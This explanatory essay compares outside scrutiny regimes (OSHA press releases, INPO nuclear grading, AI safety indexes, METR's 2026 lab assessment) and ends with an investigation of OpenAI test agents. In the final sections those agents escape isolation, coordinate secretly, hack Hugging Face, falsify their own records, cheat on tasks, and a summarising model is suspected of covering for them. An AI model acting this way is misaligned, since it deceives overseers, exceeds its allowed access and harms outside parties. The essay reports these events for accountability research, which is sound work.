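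Over the following three years, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at workplaces near an employer just above the line than near one just below it. Regional offices did not follow the rule strictly, so crossing the line raised the chance of a press release by only about 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of an actual press release, about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, a 73 per cent fall from the average of 2.3. The fall was about 36 per cent among workplaces within ten kilometres and 30 per cent among those within fifty.

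The 73 per cent figure is imprecise. Given the standard error in Johnson's appendix, the true reduction could be as small as a fifth. The direction of the effect is more certain, because he still found a reduction when he changed the statistical method, dropped the most extreme cases or compared workplaces by postal code instead of distance.

OSHA records violations only where it inspects, so recorded violations can change simply because OSHA inspects different workplaces. For example, if a press release prevented accidents at the most dangerous workplaces, OSHA would have less reason to inspect them. Johnson therefore also counted inspections that followed a serious accident. These became less common near publicised employers too, which suggests that fewer people were getting hurt.

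### One press release and 210 inspections

Johnson's best-known claim is that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. He explained the calculation in Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* (2020). In the three years after a typical release, OSHA made about 311 inspections of workplaces in the same industry within fifty kilometres, and found about 30 per cent fewer violations. Earlier research estimated that an ordinary inspection reduces violations at the same workplace by 48 per cent. Multiplying 311 by 0.30 and dividing by 0.48 gives about 194, close to the published 210, which was presumably calculated from unrounded numbers.

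An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), put the number at "at least 40". Both versions support the view that publicity achieves a lot for the effort it takes, but the estimate changed fivefold between them, so it is only a rough guide. The calculation also leaves out the effect of ordinary inspections on neighbouring employers. If those employers hear about an inspection and improve safety, OSHA would need fewer than 210 inspections.

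A press release also can't replace the inspection it reports. OSHA had detailed violations to publicise because its inspectors had legal authority to examine workplaces. Amnesty International has no such authority when it reports on a prison. The study is therefore evidence for publishing what inspectors find, but it provides little evidence about how well publicity would work for outsiders who can't inspect.

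### Who acted on the publicity

In counties with strong unions, violations near an employer named in a press release fell sharply. Johnson found no effect where unions were weak, or in "right-to-work" states, where the law bans contracts that require workers to pay union fees. His explanation is that bad publicity helps workers demand safer conditions, and that employers make improvements early to avoid the demand. Places with strong unions differ in other ways too, so the role of unions is less certain than the main result.

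Local news coverage also mattered, since the effect was larger in areas whose main newspaper was small, and small papers were more likely to print the story. Customers sometimes reacted directly. A week after OSHA publicised safety violations at a maker of food flavourings, Starbucks stopped buying from it, according to the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy.

The evidence that publicity improved compliance among the employers OSHA named is weaker. Inspectors found fewer violations on later visits to them, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Johnson excluded visits prompted by complaints, referrals or accidents. Most of the demonstrated benefit therefore came from other employers that wanted to avoid similar publicity. This is a reason for caution about AI, because publicly accusing one frontier developer could deter only a handful of similar companies. Few of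 those companies' employees belong to unions, although a researcher whom rivals want to hire may have as much bargaining power as a union member.

Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA before the national policy began, told Safety+Health that too many other things affect accident rates to credit a press release. Johnson's comparison around the threshold addresses much of that objection. Foulke also doubted that the effect would last, but the estimated effect stayed about the same size into the third year. His stronger objection was that the threshold rewards a regulator for finding one large violation. An employer with many small violations could be more dangerous and never appear in a press release.

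The policy also depended on who was in charge. Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020) reports that the first Trump administration discontinued it in 2017. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, OSHA posted nothing on its press page for a time (Humber, *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price*, 2025). By February 2026 the agency was naming employers again, including two cited after an explosion at a Pennsylvania coke works (OSHA, *News Releases*, 2026).

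### Secret grades for nuclear plants

The American nuclear industry chose private scrutiny. In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. That December the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit whose board consists mainly of their chief executives. The utilities had a strong motive to watch one another, because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them.

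The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in detail for its 2011 report, to see whether oil companies could copy it. At that time INPO inspected each of 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20 people. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest joined for that inspection only and had to come from other utilities.

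The team spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the plant, and another week or two writing up and reviewing its findings. It watched operators deal with simulated emergencies and looked at maintenance, training and how staff learned from mistakes. INPO then gave the site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. It showed the results only to the utility's chief executive and the site's managers, and passed useful lessons to other plants without naming the site.

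Once a year INPO's president took the 26 chief executives into a private room and read out the grade of every site. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, although INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At the conference dinner, in front of everyone else, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. The public never saw the grades, but reading them out in that room was a form of naming and shaming in front of the people whose respect the executives most wanted.

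INPO's oversight also affects its members' insurance. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, can see INPO's ratings and charges the best-rated sites lower premiums. It requires its members to belong to INPO or prove that they have equivalent oversight, and no utility had ever tried to prove that. INPO cannot punish a plant itself, but a utility that ignored it risked losing its insurance for damage to its reactor.

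The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them, backed up INPO's efforts. The oil spill commission describes how the two worked together on Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including workers asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and inspected again, but did not get a satisfactory response. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a plan for restarting it, a panel convened by INPO harshly criticized the plan, and by 1988 several top executives had lost their jobs.

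The case gave INPO its reputation for toughness. But private pressure had long failed to fix a plant where operators were sleeping, and it took a public regulator to shut down the reactor. The oil spill commission concluded that self-policing can supplement government but not replace it. As an example of what happens otherwise, it cited the Securities and Exchange Commission, which in 2004 let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman scrapped the programme as "fundamentally flawed" during the 2008 financial crisis.

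### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American plants certainly improved. Wallace (2011), a former utility executive, compares a typical plant in the 1980s with one about three decades after INPO's founding in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*:

| Measure | 1980s | About 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of possible output actually produced | 63% | 91% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per plant per year | 7 | 0 |
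| Workers' radiation exposure | Within legal limits | One sixth of the 1980s level |

Before Three Mile Island, American reactors had run for a combined 400 years or so without a major accident. They have since run for several thousand years without another accident on that scale. The danger probably fell, even allowing for how little anyone can infer from a single accident.

It is harder to say how much of this INPO achieved. Every utility with a reactor joined, so there are no non-members to compare with, and there is no threshold like the one Johnson used for OSHA. The NRC also tightened its requirements after the accident, and a plant that stays running earns more money whoever inspects it. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) mentions a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's influence and credited it with fewer unplanned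 shutdowns. It also quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, who calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". That is strong praise from the head of an agency that could have been INPO's rival, but the NRC is cutting its own inspections, which gives Nieh a reason to praise INPO's.

### What the public cannot check

*NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's investigative arm, then called the General Accounting Office, found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But it did find that INPO's secrecy had spread to the regulator.

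The NRC and INPO both warn the industry when a fault at one plant could occur at others, but only the NRC's warnings are public. In about 12 cases over two years, NRC staff identified a problem that deserved a public notice but decided not to issue one because INPO had already told the utilities. In one case, badly adjusted relief valves at three plants could have disabled a safety system. The utilities got the information they needed, but people who lived near the plants did not get the NRC's warning. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had sent.

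INPO's officials told GAO that confidentiality encouraged candour. They also said that managers who feared public criticism would focus on meeting legal requirements, when INPO wanted them to go well beyond those. A federal court accepted part of this argument in March 1990, ruling that the NRC could withhold INPO's reports on plant events from a campaign group. Nobody outside the industry can test either claim while the reports stay confidential.

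The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has complained that INPO and the NRC did not inspect some plants rigorously enough. It has also asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. Gunter (2019), an anti-nuclear campaigner, notes that critics call INPO the "shadow regulator", and fears that it will take over work from the NRC without leaving a public record. According to GAO, the NRC had already cut back one type of special team inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing something similar.

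This concern has become more pressing since March 2026, when the NRC voted for changes that, with others already made or proposed, reduce its baseline inspection hours by 38 per cent. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies the cuts by citing the plants' long record of good performance. When the cuts were still a proposal, an NRC employee told CNN that government inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed. If the NRC inspects less because INPO inspects well, the public will depend more on INPO's assessments, which it cannot read.

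INPO's voluntary membership may not last. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactor designs had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was "too early" to commit. These companies have not experienced an industry-wide scare, and many have not yet built a reactor that needs insurance.

AI developers would have further difficulties with this model. The oil spill commission warned that INPO's approach might not transfer easily to oil drilling, because oil companies use more varied technology and would worry about inspectors passing secrets to competitors. Nuclear plants are relatively alike, and a utility in Georgia loses little if one in Illinois learns how it trains its operators. Anthropic and OpenAI already worry about leaks through independent evaluators. INPO's practices of borrowing inspectors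 from rival companies and reading out everyone's grades to a room of chief executives would therefore be hard to reproduce in AI.

### Report cards for AI companies

Outsiders grade AI companies and publish the grades. The best known come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Its latest *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies.

Staff at the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 points for an F to 4 for an A, and kept the individual grades confidential.

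| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The first edition, in late 2024, covered six companies. Anthropic got a C, Meta failed, and the other four got a D+ or lower, according to IEEE Spectrum, as quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. So the top grade has risen by a third of a letter in about a year and a half.

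Small changes in score mean very little. OpenAI missed another C+ by 0.02, which one slightly more generous reviewer could have made up. Larger gaps are more informative. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of far more capable systems, and it is hard to attribute that to an unlucky choice of reviewers.

When the first edition of the Index came out, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said its purpose was "not to shame anybody". The institute now says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", which amounts to shaming. It is doubtful that the pressure has worked. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, which describes how a company will identify and handle dangerous capabilities. But four other companies also published or updated fuller frameworks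 as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, and the institute does not credit the Index with any company's improvement.

The reviewers also cared about promises to pause development unilaterally if models approached certain danger levels. Four leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped these promises, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. The institute told Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse the change, but a bad grade carries no financial penalty comparable to the higher premiums that a poorly rated nuclear plant pays.

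SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores companies more narrowly, on how well their policies identify, measure and control risks. In July 2025 Anthropic scored highest, at 35 per cent, and SaferAI rated no company's risk management better than "weak".

Other groups track whether companies keep particular promises, which is easier to check than whether they are safe. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then and said it would publish a revised version within three months. In May 2025 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, pointed out that xAI had missed this deadline, and the press reported it. xAI published a framework that August.

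That is about as close as the scorecards and trackers come to a traceable effect, and xAI's signing of the safety chapter of an EU code of practice in July could also explain it. A published framework may also change little inside the company. A year later, the Index's reviewers found that xAI's procedures did not link crossing a danger threshold to any decision about releasing a model.

### Grading what companies choose to show

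The Index uses public material and a survey that companies can decline to answer. Ten of its 37 indicators are about sharing information, so a company gains marks for disclosure itself. That is defensible, since disclosure helps everyone else, but a developer that tests carefully in private could score worse than one that tests carelessly and publishes a well-written report. INPO's inspectors could watch the operators at work, whereas the Index's reviewers mostly have to rely on what a company has written about itself, supplemented by news reports and research papers.

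Some of the evidence comes from elsewhere. The Index considers how models perform on safety benchmarks, which outsiders can run on any model they can use. Reviewers also compared companies' public statements with their lobbying and commercial conduct, and concluded that for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI the statements were an unreliable guide. But none of this reveals a serious internal incident that a company has kept quiet, and a company that expects low marks for admitting one has a reason not to disclose it.

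### Testing without permission

Outsiders can test a company's products themselves instead of relying on what the company reports. They need only a user account and do not have to negotiate over what they may publish. They are like human rights researchers who work from across a border, except that the company can end their access at any time by suspending the account.

Companies' terms of service often forbid what a tester has to do, such as trying to get a model to produce dangerous instructions. The rules are meant to stop criminals, but they make no clear exception for someone who wants to report the problem. VentureBeat's *Experts call for legal safe harbor* lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney among the companies whose terms often ruled out such research in 2024. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator would reproduce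 frames from well-known films. A researcher who depends on an account for other work, or who cannot afford a lawyer, may decide not to test the model.

Some developers run programmes that give approved researchers access. According to AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, these programmes can be unresponsive, which leaves researchers to wait or break the rules. They also let the company choose its examiners, and it has little reason to choose its harshest critics.

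In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), 23 researchers and others proposed that developers make two voluntary promises:

- Under a legal safe harbour, the company would not take legal action over good-faith research that follows established rules for disclosing security flaws. Those rules usually involve telling the company about a flaw and giving it time to respond before publishing.
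- Under a technical safe harbour, the company would not suspend or restrict a researcher's account for doing that work.

Researchers need both an account to test with and protection from lawsuits over their testing. Developers' promises to researchers would cover any flaw in a system, including harmful or biased answers, whereas older protections for security researchers were mainly about hacking. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a summary of the work by Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), reported that none of the seven developers they had reviewed offered comprehensive protection.

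A criminal whose account is suspended could claim to be a researcher. The proposal partly addresses this by protecting only people who follow the disclosure rules and by letting universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers, so that the company does not make every decision itself. Automated systems would still suspend some honest testers at first, because a single conversation may look the same whatever its purpose. A quick and fair appeal would therefore be important.

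The larger weakness is that a company could withdraw either promise, as several have withdrawn promises to pause. A law could fix that, but it would still protect only tests of products that the public can use. A developer may keep its most capable model inside the company for months before any customer sees it. To test that model, an evaluator needs the developer's permission or a legal right to enter.

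## METR's 2026 risk assessment of four AI companies: private reports and one public report

In February 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a non-profit evaluator based in Berkeley, California, test the most capable models they were using internally. They also gave it a good deal of information that outsiders don't normally get. METR wrote a private report for each company and then one public report. The companies could keep particular facts out of the public report but could not block its publication.

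METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. It wants to know whether developers are on track to lose control of these agents. Its funding comes mainly from foundations and individual donors, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. METR has not taken funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations from people who work at frontier AI companies. But it accepts extensive free access to the companies' models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer therefore can't cut METR's budget, but it could make METR's work more expensive or refuse it access.

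### Earlier arrangements

METR's list of model evaluations starts in March 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR did most of the evaluations in partnership with the developer, but it did a few, of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, without any company's involvement. Some people overestimated what the early partnerships involved, and METR had to explain that it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

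Some of the agreements required METR to submit its evaluation reports to the company for review and approval. METR's August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, left out some material. Sato, a member of METR's staff, later listed the cuts: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. He said that none of the cuts had affected METR's conclusions. Readers still had to take his word for that, but they knew what sort of material was missing.

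Later in 2025, METR reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could judge what the public would miss. It also asked for more evidence, and both sides revised their documents as a result. That November, METR (2025) announced a more ambitious plan to assess companies regularly and report on whether the industry as a whole posed a serious near-term risk of losing control of AI.

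### How the pilot worked

The assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March. It had five main steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the model could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going.
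2. METR tested the models and combined the results with public documents and the companies' information.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date.

The tests included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Companies also privately told METR about incidents in which their agents misbehaved. The public report came out on 19 May and ran to more than 300 pages, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements.

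A company could remove individual awkward facts from the public report, but it could not stop METR from publishing its judgment of the industry. A European government, by contrast, can withhold an entire anti-torture report but cannot remove parts of it.

METR also assessed companies, whereas evaluators usually assess a single model at its public release. An evaluator who waits for the release learns little about what the company has been doing with the model before then. METR's approach covers that period, and an evaluator can repeat it on a schedule that doesn't depend on release dates.

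METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

METR did not expect the reassuring second half of that conclusion to last. It predicted that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months, and two of those months had passed by the time the report came out. Private reports, approvals and redactions all take time, and that delay is a bigger drawback when the subject is changing this fast.

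### What the companies could keep out

A company could leave the pilot for any reason, without the public learning that it had taken part, until it approved the release of any of its non-public information. METR called this exiting silently. The private report came before the approval, so it seems a company could have read METR's assessment and then withdrawn.

Readers therefore cannot tell whether any other company joined and left. A company with a bad private report would have had the most reason to leave, so a report on the companies that stayed could make the industry look safer than it is. When Rwanda obstructed the UN's torture inspectors, they broke off their visit and said so publicly. A developer that left METR's pilot would not have faced such publicity. But METR had no legal authority and no earlier exercise to cite, and some companies might have refused to join without the option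 to leave. METR says it offered this option partly to maintain good working relationships.

Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, so METR put a one-sentence "redaction summary statement" at the top of the report. In it, METR assures readers that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. If they had, METR would have had to "qualify" the statement, as a financial auditor qualifies an opinion on a company's accounts.

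The statement is useful because it gives the evaluator a standard way to warn readers without revealing confidential information. But it depends on METR's own judgment of what was important. METR acknowledges that companies cut several interesting details supporting its main claims, and that it neither qualified the statement nor mentioned these cuts elsewhere in the report. Readers who already trusted METR lost little, but sceptics lost some of the evidence that might have persuaded them, and could not tell how much was removed or by which company.

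The draft that METR sent the companies a week before publication is less of a concern. METR told them it was a notice, not a request for approval, and made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. Human rights groups similarly send their findings to a government before publishing them.

METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. Most careful authors would cut such claims about anyone, but the omissions are a problem here because METR says its need for good relations with the companies influenced these decisions. Readers can't tell how many borderline claims a less dependent evaluator would have kept. The same need also made METR fairly selective about which redactions it contested.

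METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This probably made it easier to recruit all four, since none had to worry about coming last. But it also removed most of the pressure that public reporting can create, because customers and investors can't switch to the safer company if the report doesn't identify it. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index ranks developers but relies heavily on what they publish about themselves, whereas METR had inside access to four developers and chose not to rank them. Avoiding comparisons is also hard to reconcile with the view of Cotra, who works at METR, that companies need to know what their rivals do in enough detail to copy it.

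### METR's own rules of silence

In February 2026, as the pilot was starting, METR described its confidentiality policy, which covers everything its staff learn from developers. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed". When a company gives it access to an unreleased model, METR assigns the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everybody in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call the company the "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers evaluating the model can see what it writes.

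New employees practise answering sensitive questions in mock interviews. The policy also warns them against confirming that METR does *not* have access to a model, because a listener could work out by elimination which models it does have. It adds that betting on a public prediction market could reveal any inside knowledge they have of the subject.

METR staff may comment on a developer only on the basis of public information. They can say, for example, that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, or that one company's model did better than another's on METR's tests. Claims that no company has anything close to a certain capability should appear only in METR's official communications.

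There are good reasons for these rules. A careless remark about an unreleased model could help a competitor, and no developer would give access to an evaluator who gossiped. But until METR publishes something, the rules also restrict what the best-informed independent people can say about a new model. If a legislator asks a METR researcher whether a company is exaggerating, the researcher may have seen the answer and still have to reply from public documents. The legislator can't infer from the researcher's silence whether there is a problem, just as readers can't from a Red Cross report that mentions none.

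Restricting access probably has a drawback inside METR as well, because if only a few researchers can see a model's output, their colleagues have less chance to catch a mistake. The codenames also fit fairly well with silent exit, since staff who follow the rules would not reveal that a company had taken part.

### Who needs whom?

The best argument for the pilot is that METR learned things it could not have found out from outside. For instance, METR examined whether a company could rely on a model's chain of thought to spot bad behaviour. That depends partly on whether the company has trained the reasoning to look legible, because such training could make the reasoning a worse guide to what the model is doing. The companies told METR they had not intentionally done this. METR could not have settled the question by prompting the models. METR says the breadth of its work and the depth of its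 access let it bound the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

METR also had more editorial independence than before, because the agreements gave the companies no right to approve the public report. It admits that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability, and says future assessments should have clearer standards for what evaluators and the public get to see. Almost everything outsiders know about the pilot's compromises comes from METR.

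A reader who commented on METR's summary drew a harsher conclusion from the same admissions, that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This seems right for early 2026. METR can't do this kind of work without access, while the companies could have kept releasing models without METR. METR's own account shows that this imbalance affected the assessment's design as well as its tone.

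METR still criticised one of the participants, Anthropic. On 8 May, eleven days before the four-company report, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI automating research and development. METR thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low. It objected to Anthropic's reliance on a small staff survey and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic was planning to revise the report, so METR also reviewed the changes, but it published both reviews and advised readers to use the original review.

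METR evidently kept its access after the criticism. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But METR had still agreed in its review that the risk was very low, because evidence from elsewhere supported that conclusion. A finding that the risk was unacceptable would test the relationship much more.

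Anthropic has since gained more reason to want outside evaluators. It signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators, and it says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions. This helps evaluators as a group more than it helps METR, because Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture and could give more of the work to whichever evaluator it finds easiest to deal with.

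### The planned second round

METR said in May that it tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026. By 5 December, it had not listed a second report on the four companies and had instead taken on narrower projects, including an investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's agents in August and later work inside OpenAI. A second round could have begun without an announcement, and METR's confidentiality rules would discourage staff from mentioning it.

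METR lists a second risk assessment exercise, from August to October, but it covered only Anthropic and one question, how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. Again METR took no payment but used free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for their models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

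METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true factor were close to 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up.

METR could freely share these broad conclusions, but not most of the reasons for them. According to the redaction summary in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

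The formal terms of a review agreement are a poor guide to how much a company will redact. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes were still working under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto their entire review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but Anthropic redacted none of it.

| METR publication in 2026 | Company's power over it | What METR disclosed about redactions |
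|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Could redact its own non-public information | None important to the conclusions, except where noted |
| Misalignment review, October | Could veto the review or redact any part | None |
| Acceleration assessment, November | Could redact non-public information | Majority of the most informative evidence |

The most likely reason is that the October review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report, so it contained less that a competitor could use. A company will want to remove more from a review when the reviewer has had better access, even if the reviewer has a right to publish.

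Even so, METR's access let it check one of Anthropic's public claims. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was not false, but readers could easily have taken it to mean a much smaller number.

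A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic for the full version. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the redacted material was commercially sensitive. White said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's findings and accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify them.

The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that this was no reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December. Anthropic would find it hard to refuse on the grounds it had given, unless it thinks the committee would leak the material.

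## The Hugging Face incident: outside investigators and a company's incident data

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents in the test. It meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They broke into parts of its systems and copied some private data. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

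METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, then investigated what the agents had done. METR's four-company assessment had judged what agents might do, but this time it had to reconstruct past events from records that OpenAI held. Platformer points out that OpenAI let the investigators in voluntarily and that no law required it to make so much detail public.

### Six days at OpenAI

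On 28 July METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate incidents in which AI agents act against human intent. METR wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious to deeper investigation, according to The Decoder. A central question in the proposal was how training had produced the behaviour. The next day METR and Redwood agreed terms with OpenAI that left this question out.

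The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. The agreement, as described by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, covered seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
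3. What were the agents' main actions, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The investigators could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also could not examine the extent of the security breach or OpenAI's safeguards and response.

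OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. It explained that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. Those dates make sense for a study of the attack, but agents had been leaving one another messages during training since May, and they broke further into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Almost all the records the investigators saw dated from 7 July or later.

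The team was originally going to spend two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, and the evidence grew considerably. Most of it was transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | The full archive of the agents' message board arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The team found that these transcripts covered only a minority of the attack |
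| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The team could trace nearly all the messages, and found that agents had falsified parts of their own records |

The archive contained more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

### Finding out what was missing

OpenAI had picked the first 285 or so transcripts, mostly by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much these left out, the investigators took random messages from the archive and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They could find the author of only three of 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much fuller set. The investigators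 tested that set with 100 random messages and could link all but one to an agent.

Much like the list of detainees that the Red Cross asks for, the message archive let outsiders find out whom they had not yet seen. If the work had ended after two days, the public report would have relied on less than a third of the activity, and on transcripts that the company had chosen. OpenAI deserves some credit for checking the gap and then filling most of it.

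The archive also came from OpenAI, which copied it on 20 July. By then, agents had gained powers that could have let them delete messages. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that the agents had deleted any, but could not rule it out.

### A missing model and an unreliable assistant

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The investigators could not run the internal model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

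Cutting off access to a model that had just broken into another company was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from running experiments that might have distinguished between possible causes of the misbehaviour. For example, an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the test's tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, which seems to have pushed agents towards cheating. With access to the model, the investigators could have repeated the test using only solvable tasks to see how much of the misbehaviour remained.

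The team also had far too much to read, with many transcripts running to millions of tokens, so it had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol search and summarise them. The analysis used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and their mistakes sometimes went unnoticed for a while. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, the summary did not make clear that an agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description. Because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, the team could not rule out that it was covering for other agents, although they noticed no specific lies.

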